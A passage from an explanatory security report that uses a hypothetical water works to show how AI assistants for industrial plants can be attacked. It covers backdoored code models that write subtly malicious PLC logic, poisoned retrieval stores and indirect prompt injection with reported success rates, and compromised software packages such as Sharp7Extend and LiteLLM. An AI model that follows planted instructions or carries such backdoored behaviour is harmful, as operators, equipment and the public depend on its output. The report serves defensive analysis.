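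This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish one. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. With that smaller amount, the command appeared for only 1.4% of triggered requests, even with 32 attempts. That was a single training run with the rare symbols as the trigger, and the company name might have worked better. Still, it isn't safe to assume that 250 web pages are enough to make a model do something this harmful.

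Whether larger models are easier or harder to poison also seems to depend on the behaviour being planted. In the company-name tests, success over 32 attempts rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% for the two larger ones. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one brand over another. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models more than ten times as large kept less than 15%.

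Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. They are particularly concerned about malicious code adapted to each project, but leave open whether poisoned web text could plant it as durably as a fixed command. An attacker who wanted the water works' assistant to write a subtly harmful program would need adapted code, because the program has to fit the works' own tank and pump.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning

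An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can already plant this kind of behaviour. In *RTL-Breaker* (2024), researchers backdoored models that write chip designs. When a request for a small adding circuit contained the word "arithmetic", the model produced a less efficient design that still added correctly, so a test that checked only the sums would have passed it. The equivalent at the water works might be a program that keeps the tank at a safe depth but starts and stops the pump so often that the pump wears out early.

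Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, built a backdoor that needs no special trigger word. They fine-tuned models to complete Python programs and made a formatting style the trigger. Many projects automatically format all their code in one style, so programmers on a project that uses the trigger style would activate the backdoor just by using the assistant. In the strongest case, a model given code in that style responded 95% of the time with code that failed to check its inputs properly. Scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%, and a tool that scans finished code for known flaws didn't stop the attack.

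The attacker in that study publishes the poisoned model on a site such as Hugging Face and advertises it as secure, and programmers might well prefer it. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents by fine-tuning them on poisoned examples, then used a second, lighter round of training to repair any loss of quality. The attacks succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. The poisoned models could beat the clean one on standard tests, so a company comparing models by test scores could choose a poisoned one.

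### Why PLC code is a special case

Programmers publish large amounts of Python, but most plant owners keep their control programs private, and programs written for one maker's controllers often need changes to run on another's. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, 2025) describes PLC programming as a field with little data and reports better results when the assistant looks up relevant material before it writes. Schneider Electric's *Engineering at scale* (2025) says that early experiments with general-purpose tools produced generic code that was unusable in plants. Schneider Electric has an interest in making this claim because it makes controllers and promotes AI tools for programming them, but the shortage of public examples is still a problem for anyone training a model.

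Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean training data made little difference in their poisoning tests, which suggests that a shortage of clean PLC code doesn't by itself make poison more damaging. The shortage probably helps an attacker in other ways. Developers who need PLC examples have only a few places to find them, so an attacker can guess where to plant some. Developers also have more reason to use a model that someone else has already fine-tuned for PLC programming.

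PLC code is also harder to judge from the code alone. Suppose the water works' program stops the pump at 3.9 metres instead of 3.5. The program is sound as software, so a scanner that looks for unsafe programming habits would find nothing. Only someone who knows the height of the tank can tell that it will overflow. *Fine-Tune LLMs for PLC Code Security* (2025) notes that Structured Text is prone to subtle logic flaws and is hard to check with two common methods: examining code without running it, and running it on many generated inputs.

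The effects are also physical. If an office program corrupts a file, staff can usually restore a backup, but restoring yesterday's program at the water works won't repair a pump damaged by running dry.

### STBack, an attack on PLC code assistants

*Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (An, Xiaoxia and colleagues, 2026) presents STBack, which it describes as the first stealthy backdoor attack on language models that write PLC code. The attacker is someone who can fine-tune the model, such as a dishonest supplier or a stranger who shares a ready-made model online. The paper mentions Siemens' copilots as examples of the products that motivated the research, but an outsider couldn't use this attack on a model that Siemens or Microsoft hosts without first gaining access to the training process or its data.

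The researchers wrote six patterns for adding malicious logic to PLC programs and used them to create poisoned examples. A three-stage automated process then made the additions harder to notice. Each example paired a request containing the trigger with a malicious program, and fine-tuning on these pairs taught the model to associate the trigger with malicious code. The trigger is part of the meaning of the request and looks harmless to someone reading it.

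The attack succeeded 82.92% of the time on average across several language models. The malicious programs were more than 95% similar in meaning to harmless ones and passed the researchers' quality validation. The existing defences they tried did not work against the trigger.

A high similarity figure shows that the malicious code is hard to spot, but it gives a plant owner very little indication of how much damage the code could do. A long program can be almost identical to a safe one and still differ in the one line that decides when the pump stops.

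This attack leaves evidence, because a poisoned code assistant has to write the malicious logic into a program, where an engineer can read it before it reaches the PLC. In a poisoned anomaly detector, the bad behaviour is stored among thousands of numbers that no one can interpret.

### Would anyone catch it before it reached the pump?

Engineers are expected to review generated code before putting it into a controller. Siemens describes its agent's output as ready for an engineer's review, and Schneider Electric says that experts review and validate the code before they deploy it. How much this review protects against these attacks depends on what the reviewers check for.

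A compiler turns the program into a form that the PLC can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, which helps catch ordinary mistakes. *AutoPLC* (2024) describes a system that writes code for Siemens and other controllers, and over 90% of its programs compiled in a test of 914 tasks. But a compiler has no information about the tank, so it will accept a limit of either 3.5 or 3.9 metres.

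Automated quality scores are also weak protection, and the STBack results count most directly against them. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* uses BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of two texts matches, as a quick first check of generated programs before other checks that include human review. Such a score can flag a program that is badly wrong, but it would probably miss a malicious change to a single line, and the STBack programs were designed to stay close to harmless code.

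Simulation is a better test because it shows what the program does. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) evaluates generated programs one scan at a time. In each scan, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. *PLCWorld* (2026) connects generated programs to a simulated plant, so that the program's commands change the readings it receives next. If the limit were always 3.9 metres, a simulation of the water works would show the tank overflowing the first time it filled.

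A malicious program could avoid this by behaving properly until a rare plant state occurs. That state would be a second trigger, separate from the one in the engineer's request. If the simulation never reaches it, the tank fills and empties correctly. The engineer would have to think to test that state, and might well ask the same assistant to suggest the tests.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, propose using formal verification to search for dormant malicious logic of this kind. Formal verification analyses a program mathematically to find out whether any inputs could make it break a stated rule. For the water works, the rule might be that the pump must never run when the depth is above 3.5 metres. The method can then find a violation that no one thought to simulate, and the tool also tries to work out what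 would trigger the malicious logic. The method can't help if nobody wrote the rule down, or if the false reading comes from the sensor and the program acts on it correctly.

The remaining check is the engineer's review. An engineer who knows the plant and reads a short pump program line by line has a good chance of noticing a wrong limit or a condition with no obvious purpose. That chance falls as programs get longer, and Schneider Electric promises that AI will let experts review and deploy code in a fraction of the time. Engineers who use these tools to save time have less time to look for a line that a competent attacker has made look routine.

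## What can an altered document store make an operator's assistant say or do?

An attacker can make the water works' document assistant give bad advice by getting a false page into its retrieval corpus. The page takes effect as soon as the software adds it, so the attacker doesn't have to poison training data or wait for the model to be retrained.

### From a manual to an answer

RAG starts by splitting every document into passages, because a manual of several hundred pages is too long to give to a language model with each question. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions.

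The splitting and embedding happen before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, the retriever, which is the search part of the system, turns it into a vector too and ranks the passages by similarity. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(q,t)=\frac{q\cdot t}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector and *t* is the passage's. A score near 1 means the question and passage cover nearly the same topic, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The system then gives the question and the few highest-ranked passages to the language model, which uses them to write its answer.

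Suppose the motor of the works' pump has overheated and a safety switch has shut it off. The operator asks the assistant how long to wait before restarting it, and the retriever passes on the top three passages.

| Passage in the store | Similarity to the question | Does the model read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Works' procedure: after an overheating trip, wait 30 minutes | 0.84 | Yes |
| Pump maker's manual: limits on starts per hour | 0.79 | Yes |
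| Maintenance ticket: last summer's trip and its cause | 0.71 | Yes |
| Pump maker's manual: replacing a seal | 0.52 | No |
| Regulator's guidance on keeping records | 0.31 | No |

The assistant answers "30 minutes". An attacker would want it to answer "five minutes", so that the operator restarts the motor while it is still hot. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) derives two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retriever must pick it, and the language model must change its answer after reading it.

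A false waiting time in the middle of the pump's warranty terms might score 0.48, and the model would never see it. A passage that only repeated the operator's question might score 0.95 and come first, but it would contain nothing false for the model to copy. A passage about restarting after an overheating trip that gives the time as five minutes might score 0.88. It would push the maintenance ticket out of the top three, and the model would then read two different waiting times and have to choose between them. The attacker's chance of success is therefore a product:

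$$P(\text{wrong answer})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Zou and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with a store of Wikipedia text. When they planted only copies of the question, the retriever returned them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to 3% of the questions. When they added a short false passage to each copy, the figure rose to 97%.

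### Five false passages among millions

The 97% success rate came from planting five passages per question in a store of 2,681,468 texts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. On two other question sets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, whose stores hold about 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the attack succeeded 99% and 91% of the time. Zou and colleagues tried eight language models, and the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly.

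The attacker in these tests couldn't read the store or query the language model. Access to the search model's internal settings made little difference, and with PaLM 2 it sometimes lowered the success rate slightly. Hiding the search model would therefore apparently do little to stop this attack, which matters for nuclear plants that use the public FERMI search models.

The attack worked despite the size of the store because the retriever passed only five texts to the model, and the attacker had planted five. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved text was planted, so the model rarely received the correct answer. At the water works, three false passages with high enough scores would push the real procedure out of the top three, whether the store held a thousand other documents or a million.

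### Can a single passage do it?

Planting one passage is easier and less conspicuous, but the model then usually reads correct passages too, so the false one has to be more convincing.

CorruptRAG, an attack from 2025, plants a passage that calls the correct answer outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current. In one version, a language model rewords the passage so that it looks less like a template. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate passage that acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and names several authorities that supposedly accept the new one.

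The table shows their results beside the original PoisonedRAG figures and those from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which reran many attacks under the same conditions with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Several members of Zhang and Xin's team had also helped to develop CorruptRAG. The four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, are the ones Lu and colleagues used.

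| Attack | Passages per question | Language model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | GPT-4o mini | 62% | 81% | 81% |
| PoisonedRAG | 1 | Four small models | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded | 5 | GPT-4o mini | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded | 1 | Four small models | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
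| ToxicRAG | 1 | Four small models | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The figure of five passages per question in the GPT-4o mini rows is inferred from the benchmark's retrieval scores, which are too high for any other number. The benchmark's 88% for CorruptRAG on Natural Questions therefore doesn't show what one passage can do.

The ToxicRAG results need more caution. Lu and colleagues searched small subsets of the full stores, which hold millions of texts. For Natural Questions they kept 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, one for each question, so nearly half of the store was false. For MS MARCO they kept 9,139 genuine passages, so the planted share was about 1%, and the attacks succeeded least often there. Each figure also comes from a single run of 100 questions, and the different attacks may not have been tested on the same questions.

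Still, their comparison suggests that wording matters more than rank. On Natural Questions, a planted passage came first in 90% of searches when they used PoisonedRAG and in only 47% when they used ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG changed about twice as many answers or more. (These counts include passages planted for a different question.)

A document in ToxicRAG's style would resemble advisories that equipment makers send to plants, which quote an old instruction, describe a fault found in service and give a new instruction. A false advisory about the pump's restart time would look like many genuine ones.

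### Instructions hidden in a document

A planted passage can also contain an instruction instead of a false fact. The language model receives the question and the retrieved passages together as text, and it can't reliably distinguish information from instructions. If a passage in the pump manual includes an instruction to answer in a certain way, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

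Zou and colleagues found that hidden instructions succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 97% for false facts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, hidden instructions did better, succeeding 94% of the time compared with 62% for false facts. The two groups used different language models, so a plant owner can't assume that a result for one model holds for another. Hidden instructions are easier to detect than false facts, such as a wrong waiting time, because detectors can look for text that gives orders to a model.

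Most attacks on a retrieval corpus require the attacker to guess what someone will ask. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *POISONCRAFT* by writing planted passages that match a wide range of questions. Each passage contains an instruction to recommend a website of the attacker's choosing, and the rest of the answer stays correct. The water works' operator might get the right waiting time for the pump, followed by a link to a fake page of software updates. An operator who has checked the waiting time might well trust the link too.

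This attack needs more material. Shao and colleagues planted passages equal to 0.5% of the store, which would be 100 passages in a store of 20,000. They assumed the attacker could inspect the retriever, but report that the passages kept some of their effect on retrievers the attacker hadn't seen.

If the assistant can also take actions, such as opening a work order, a passage inserted into the document store can influence those actions. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that look up earlier solutions before planning a task and found that existing attacks worked on them with few changes. An attacker could also insert an instruction for such an agent to send plant information out.

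### A retriever that misbehaves on certain words

Besides falsifying documents, an attacker can plant a backdoor in the retriever itself that a word in the question triggers. At the water works, the word might be "restart". The retriever would then give a very high score to any passage that carried a secret mark, whatever the passage was about.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, built a backdoored retriever for assistants that look up example code before writing a program. Their attacker publishes the retriever on a site such as Hugging Face and presents it as an improved model. The attacker also plants a few pieces of insecure code in places where developers collect examples. The trigger is a common word in programmers' requests, such as "file".

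When a request contained the trigger, the compromised retriever put planted code among its top five results 51% of the time, although that code made up less than 0.05% of the store. An earlier attack of this kind did so about 1% of the time. GPT-4o then wrote insecure code in more than 40% of the targeted cases. On other requests, the retriever did almost as well as a clean one, so a plant owner who tested it on ordinary questions would probably accept it.

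Li and colleagues tested only code, so their result is most relevant to the works' code-writing assistant, because it also reads example code from suppliers. The attack would work the same way on a document assistant, but the success rate could be quite different. The attack also requires two separate intrusions, one into the search model and one into the store.

### Competition for the top few places

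A planted passage succeeds less often when the store contains more texts with the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding such texts to the Natural Questions store, where most searches had originally found only one correct text among the top five. Adding a moderate number cut the success rate of CorruptRAG's reworded version from 88% to 50%, and adding a larger number cut it to 20%. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then 3%.

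As a simple precaution, the water works could therefore put the 30-minute rule in the procedure, the training notes and the alarm guide, so that a search finds it several times. Someone would have to keep all the copies up to date, because if the works changed the rule and missed one, the store would contain the kind of conflict that CorruptRAG creates on purpose.

Attackers can also interfere with each other. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when several attackers plant different false answers to the same question. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 74% of the time alone but 8% of the time against rivals, mainly because the rivals' passages displaced its own from the search results. The success rate of GASLITE, which tunes its passages closely to the retriever, fell only from 87% to 58%.

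That result is reassuring for questions that many people want to influence, such as which games console to buy, but much less so for a plant. Few attackers are likely to try to influence an answer about how long a small town's pump should cool down, so one who did would probably have no rivals.

### Defences built for retrieval

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences. The table shows how often the model still gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions with six of them in place. The seventh, another filter, did no better than the perplexity filter.

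| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | Hidden instruction | CorruptRAG, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 94% | 88% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before searching | 62% | 93% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes passages with unusual wording | 60% | 94% | 89% |
| AstuteRAG | Compares passages with what the model already knows | 58% | 42% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model reason about which passages are useful | 57% | 41% | 62% |
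| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | Filters suspicious groups of passages and adds further checks | 5% | 3% | 4% |

The filters fail because the planted passages are ordinary, fluent prose. RobustRAG limits how much any one passage can influence the result, which helps as long as most of the passages are genuine.

TrustRAG looks like the best of the defences, but the system it protected answered only about 70% of questions correctly under these attacks. Against another attack, which had failed even without a defence, adding TrustRAG cut correct answers from 99% to 82%. Operators might not welcome an assistant that is harder to fool but more often wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the best defences only partly reduce the threat.

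The choice of language model also mattered. Of ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, Anthropic's Claude resisted planted passages much better than the others. A model can evidently learn not to rely fully on retrieved text, but newer models need to be tested separately.

Researchers have paid far less attention to keeping false passages out of the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135 studies by the point at which an attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 studies that were mainly about attacks, 42 examined attacks that begin by putting false material into the store. Only four of the 56 defence studies examined defences that act at that point, by recording where documents came from, controlling who could add them or tracing a bad answer back to the passage behind it. Xu and colleagues also found that few researchers had tested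 a defence against an attacker who knew how it worked, so the 5% for TrustRAG may be optimistic.

### From trivia to pump manuals

Nearly all of these figures come from questions with a short factual answer, such as who runs a company or who played a part in a film. No published experiment seems to have inserted false passages among real plant manuals, tickets and advisories and measured how often the assistant's advice changes.

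The closest work is *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026), which describes CLARITY, a system that reads manuals and proposes settings for sensors, valves and other equipment on an industrial network. The paper's security analysis considers an attacker who can change passages in the document store to add hidden instructions, false values or keywords that raise a passage's rank. CLARITY checks each proposed setting against fixed rules, so it should reject a value outside the safe range even if the language model has proposed it. The main remaining danger is a wrong but plausible value within that range. The analysis is based on the system's design and gives no success rates.

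A plant's assistant should be harder to attack than a trivia system for several reasons. PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker knows the exact question, but an operator could ask about the pump in many ways. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks worked less well in longer conversations, where the software rewrites each question before searching. Splitting long documents can also cut a planted passage in two, and *Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier attacks work only on documents short enough to avoid being split. Splitting helps protect long manuals, but maintenance tickets and many advisories are short enough to stay whole.

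Other differences favour the attacker. A language model has probably read who runs OpenAI many times in training, so it has a reason to doubt a passage that names someone else. But it has never read how long the works' pump needs to cool down, so AstuteRAG's comparison with the model's own knowledge would be of little use. The correct cooling time may also appear in just one document, much as most searches of the original Natural Questions store found only one correct text. An attacker who has the pump's manual also has its list of alarms, and could use it to predict some of the operators' questions.

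The trivia experiments are good evidence that the mechanism would work in a plant, because the software is the same, but they don't reliably show how often it would work.

### Who can write to the store?

All of these attacks depend on getting a passage into the store, which the experiments assume the attacker can do. At the water works, that would be harder for some documents than for others.

The works' own procedures are probably the best protected, if only a few people can approve a change. Zou and colleagues point out that an insider could still plant text in a company's private store. Manuals and advisories come from the pump maker, sometimes through a distributor, so an attacker could get a false one into the store by breaking into the maker's website or by sending a convincing email to the person who files the documents. Shao and colleagues name company portals, wikis and community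 forums as places where material may enter a store without strict checks.

Maintenance tickets may be the easiest way to get false text into the document store. Technicians and outside contractors write them every day, and nobody reviews them as carefully as procedures. A human reader would give a contractor's ticket less weight than an approved procedure, but the similarity score doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A ticket that describes a trip in everyday words may match an operator's question about it better than the formal procedure does.

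The plant owner can correct this by labelling each passage with its source and telling the system to prefer approved documents. CLARITY records the document and page for every passage. Its security analysis recommends digital signatures, which let software check that a document came from the named publisher and that nobody has changed it since. A signature wouldn't stop a false advisory signed by the pump maker's own compromised systems.

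Showing the operator the source also helps. An operator who sees that "five minutes" comes from a contractor's ticket can look up the procedure. But if the procedure itself has been altered, citing it would make the false figure more convincing.

### From a wrong answer to a switching action

Thapa and colleagues illustrate their framework with a hypothetical scenario in which a planted document could lead to physical problems on an electricity grid.

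A company that runs high-voltage lines buys an assistant to help with faults, maintenance planning and control-room decisions. The assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on how the grid is connected, advisories from equipment makers and internal procedures. An attacker compromises one of the outside sources. Later, while the grid is under strain, an operator asks for help, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. Switching connects or disconnects parts of the grid, so a wrong action can overload the lines still in service.

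In the scenario, the operator is short of time, tired of alerts and missing some of the facts, and carries out the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. This may change protection settings, which control when equipment disconnects, or the assumptions behind plans for sharing out generation. Neighbouring systems come under more stress. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which makes the mistake harder to find and slows the recovery.

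The experiments on RAG measure only how often a planted passage leads to a wrong answer. They don't measure how an attacker would get into an equipment maker's documents or how often a trained operator would follow bad advice. A grid company may also have a second person approve switching or have software simulate it first. Each extra step lowers the chance that the attack succeeds, so a 90% success rate in a trivia experiment implies a much lower chance of a wrong switching action.

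The consequences depend on whether the remaining safeguards work independently of the assistant. If the water works' operator restarts the pump after five minutes, the overheating switch will probably trip it again, because the switch measures the motor's temperature and doesn't use the document store. False advice to raise the temperature at which the switch trips could lead to a much worse outcome.

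## How do libraries, model files and updates carry a compromise into the plant?

A false page in the document store has to get past whoever files the documents. The software behind the assistant gets much less scrutiny, because the plant owner never sees most of it. Each of the water works' three AI systems came from a vendor that built it largely from other people's components.

### The chain behind one assistant

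The table follows the document assistant back through an invented but plausible chain of suppliers.

| Component | Its job | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | Answers the operator's questions | The plant owner |
| Search model | Turns passages and questions into vectors | The vendor, from a public site |
| Agent framework | Passes questions, passages and answers between the parts | The vendor |
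| Gateway library | Sends each question to a language model | The framework's developers |
| Security scanner | Checks the gateway's code before each release | The gateway's developers |

The plant owner made only one of these five choices. The gateway is an indirect dependency, installed because the framework needs it, and the vendor may not know it is there. The scanner runs on the gateway developers' build system, the computers that test a program and package it for release, and never at the vendor or the plant. But an attacker who controls the scanner can run code on those computers and may be able to change what the developers release.

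Most of the assembly is automatic. An installer such as Python's pip takes a list of packages and downloads them from a public registry. Each package can list others that it needs, and the installer downloads those too, until nothing is missing. If a list names an exact version, which programmers call pinning, the installer fetches that version every time. Otherwise it usually fetches the newest, so the same instructions can produce different software on different days, even though nobody at the vendor decided to change anything.

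Unlike office software, the anomaly detector needs a library that fetches the depth and pump state from the PLC. In 2025 researchers found a sabotaged library of this kind.

### Sharp7Extend, a look-alike for Siemens controllers

Sharp7 is a popular library that lets Microsoft .NET programs exchange data with Siemens S7 PLCs. Someone using the name shanhai666 published Sharp7Extend, which looked like an add-on for it, on NuGet, the public registry for .NET packages. Sharp7 contains no AI, but an AI system that reads or changes values in a Siemens PLC needs a similar library, and its vendor could pick the wrong package as easily as any other programmer.

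*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes how Sharp7Extend worked. Pandya works for Socket, a company that sells tools for blocking such packages, and published extracts of the code. Sharp7Extend included a complete, unmodified copy of Sharp7, so it did what a programmer would expect, but it also had two harmful additions. One shut down the whole program about one time in five, without an error message. It was active as soon as someone installed the package and will stop on 6 June 2028. The other interfered with writes, the commands that change values in the PLC. Writes worked normally for a random 30 to 90 minutes after the program started, and then about 80% of them failed while appearing to succeed.

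Suppose the water works' control-room software used this package. An engineer installs it, starts and stops the pump from the screen a few times, sees the pump respond and signs off after 20 minutes. By the afternoon, four commands in five no longer reach the PLC. The operator clicks "stop", the screen registers the click, and the pump keeps running. The PLC still stops the pump at 3.5 metres, because its program doesn't use the package. The tank is in danger when the operator has to override the PLC, for example because the depth sensor has failed.

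The crashes can keep the silent failures from starting. Pandya estimates that a program carrying out ten PLC operations a minute would crash after about 30 seconds if every operation carried the one-in-five risk. The silent failures begin only after a delay of 30 to 90 minutes, which starts over whenever the program restarts. To reach them, the program would have to survive at least 300 operations in a row, and the chance of that is 0.8³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁹. It would probably also crash during a one-minute test. The silent failures therefore mainly threaten programs that rarely call the function that can trigger a crash, perhaps only once when they connect to the PLC.

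The same account published 11 other packages. Three were harmless, which made the account look trustworthy, and eight were malicious packages for working with databases. These eight activate much later. One version of their code starts crashing programs on 8 August 2027, and the others start on 29 November 2028. Pandya points out that by then the programmers who installed the packages may have moved to other jobs, and the crashes will look like random faults.

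The nine malicious packages were downloaded 9,488 times in total. That figure doesn't separate Sharp7Extend from the database packages, and a download may mean only that a programmer tried the package or an automated system copied it. Pandya reported no affected plant.

### LiteLLM, a genuine package with malicious releases

LiteLLM, a gateway like the one in the table, lets one program send requests to any of more than 100 language model providers, so it often holds the secret keys those providers use to identify customers. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP published two poisoned versions of it. Unlike Sharp7Extend, these were releases of the real project, as Datadog Security Labs points out, so a developer who checked the name would still have installed them.

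The compromise started with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua that searches software for known security flaws. Attackers had already broken into Trivy once. Aqua disclosed that attack on 1 March and replaced its access keys, but it didn't cancel all the old ones at the same time. According to Aqua's explanation in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), an attacker with a key that still worked could have copied the new ones. On 19 March, TeamPCP compromised the scanner again.

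LiteLLM's build system used a scanner called Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in that system. LiteLLM had not pinned the version of Trivy, the scanner ran in the same environment as the other build steps, and that environment permanently held the keys for publishing new releases. Trivy could therefore read the keys, although it did not need them. The attackers then apparently bypassed the build system and uploaded their versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the compromise.

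LiteLLM's managers and PyPI both name Trivy as the cause, but this step is less certain than the rest. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* checked a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March, and every one showed a clean version of the scanner. The sample could have missed a run that used a compromised version, and the investigation was still open at the time.

The first poisoned version, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both carried malicious code in the gateway's server program, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Version 1.82.8 also added a file whose code ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the computer used LiteLLM. That code collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

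A mistake in the malware exposed the theft, which might otherwise have gone on for much longer. Each start of Python launched another copy, which launched another, until a researcher's computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the researcher, Callum McMahon, traced the problem to the new package.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine, so its figure is probably more reliable. The first warning alone took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive.

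People and automated systems downloaded the poisoned versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so it would normally have had around 258,000 over the same period. This suggests that nearly half of the installs fetched a poisoned version because they requested the newest release instead of a fixed, or "pinned", one. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run bundle of the gateway and its dependencies, was safe because it pinned its components.

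Other software could also install the package without anyone requesting it. SOCRadar, a security company, lists five frameworks that could do this, including MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models. The company that built the water works' anomaly detector could therefore have installed the package, a gateway to language models, even though its product contains no language model.

### How many organisations did it reach?

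In August 2026 several security companies analysed data stolen in the campaign. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reported CloudSEK's count of affected organisations, which included Siemens, Nvidia, Samsung and Deutsche Bahn. CloudSEK also found about 434,000 affected build pipelines (automated sequences that test and package software).

CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) separates exposure, where evidence links an organisation to an affected component, from confirmed compromise, where someone has verified that the malicious code ran or that attackers used what it stole. The 2,500 organisations are listed as exposed, so the presence of Siemens among them doesn't show that anyone broke into the company or its industrial products.

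The reported cause was also corrected. SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations were already in the stolen data before the poisoned LiteLLM versions appeared. Within two days, SecurityWeek ran a new headline blaming Trivy instead. SOCRadar's figure implies that about 125 organisations appeared only after the LiteLLM release, although some of those that Trivy had already exposed may have installed LiteLLM as well. Corgea (2026) cites a narrower count by another company, StepSecurity, of 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations between 19 and 24 March.

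The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), coordinated with CISA, confirms that the group modified both Trivy and LiteLLM and warns that other criminals are likely to use the stolen credentials long afterwards. It does not estimate the number of victims. Some companies reported problems, including the AI recruiting firm Mercor, which in April was investigating a breach linked to LiteLLM. An extortion group claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of Mercor's data.

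The credentials stolen in the campaign could give an attacker a way to tamper with a plant's AI, even though the malware did not look for pumps or PLCs and Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI systems. If the document assistant's vendor had kept its publishing keys on an infected computer, the thieves could have sent the water works a malicious update. A stolen database password could have let them add a passage giving the wrong restart time for the pump.

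WaterISAC, which distributes security warnings to water companies, makes a similar point in *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* (2026). A company that develops no software can still be at risk through a vendor's tool or a stolen credential. Neither WaterISAC nor the FBI describes an attack on a plant that began this way.

### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, with separate environments for each step and keys that expire quickly, but it still published another malicious version on 21 October 2026.

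This time the attackers controlled the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). They used one account to change the release process, another to approve the change and the third to delete the records. Requiring a second person to approve each release couldn't help, because the attackers had that person's account too.

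LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a valid signature would not have warned users. The poisoned package stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. The official container image was safe in March, but in October it carried the malicious code for more than two and a half hours, including under a label containing the word "stable". The attackers began testing stolen cloud keys about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems.

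Waiting a few days before installing any new version would have kept out both the March and October releases. But waiting also delays security fixes. LiteLLM suspects that the October attackers first got in through a recently patched flaw in a gateway it ran for its own use. A plant owner who holds back every update for a week leaves such flaws open for an extra week, when attackers may already know about them.

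### What arrives with a model file?

The document assistant's search model comes from a public site, usually as a folder of files. One file holds the weights, and others hold settings, text templates and sometimes program code. An attacker can use any of these files to carry a compromise into the plant.

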